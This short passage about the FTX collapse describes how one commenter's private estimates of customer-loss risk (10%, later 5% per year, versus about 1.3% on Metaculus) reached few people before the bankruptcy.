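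FTX is also an example of private risk estimates reaching too few people. One commenter on MacAskill's reflections had estimated in November 2021 that customers had a 10% chance per year of losing their money. They lowered this to 5% in March 2022. Forecasters on the public website Metaculus later put the risk at about 1.3%. The commenter was thinking of losses from hackers or bad investments, not fraud. They tried to discuss their concerns with others, but many were busy or worried about sharing sensitive information. The commenter lost some of their own savings in the bankruptcy.
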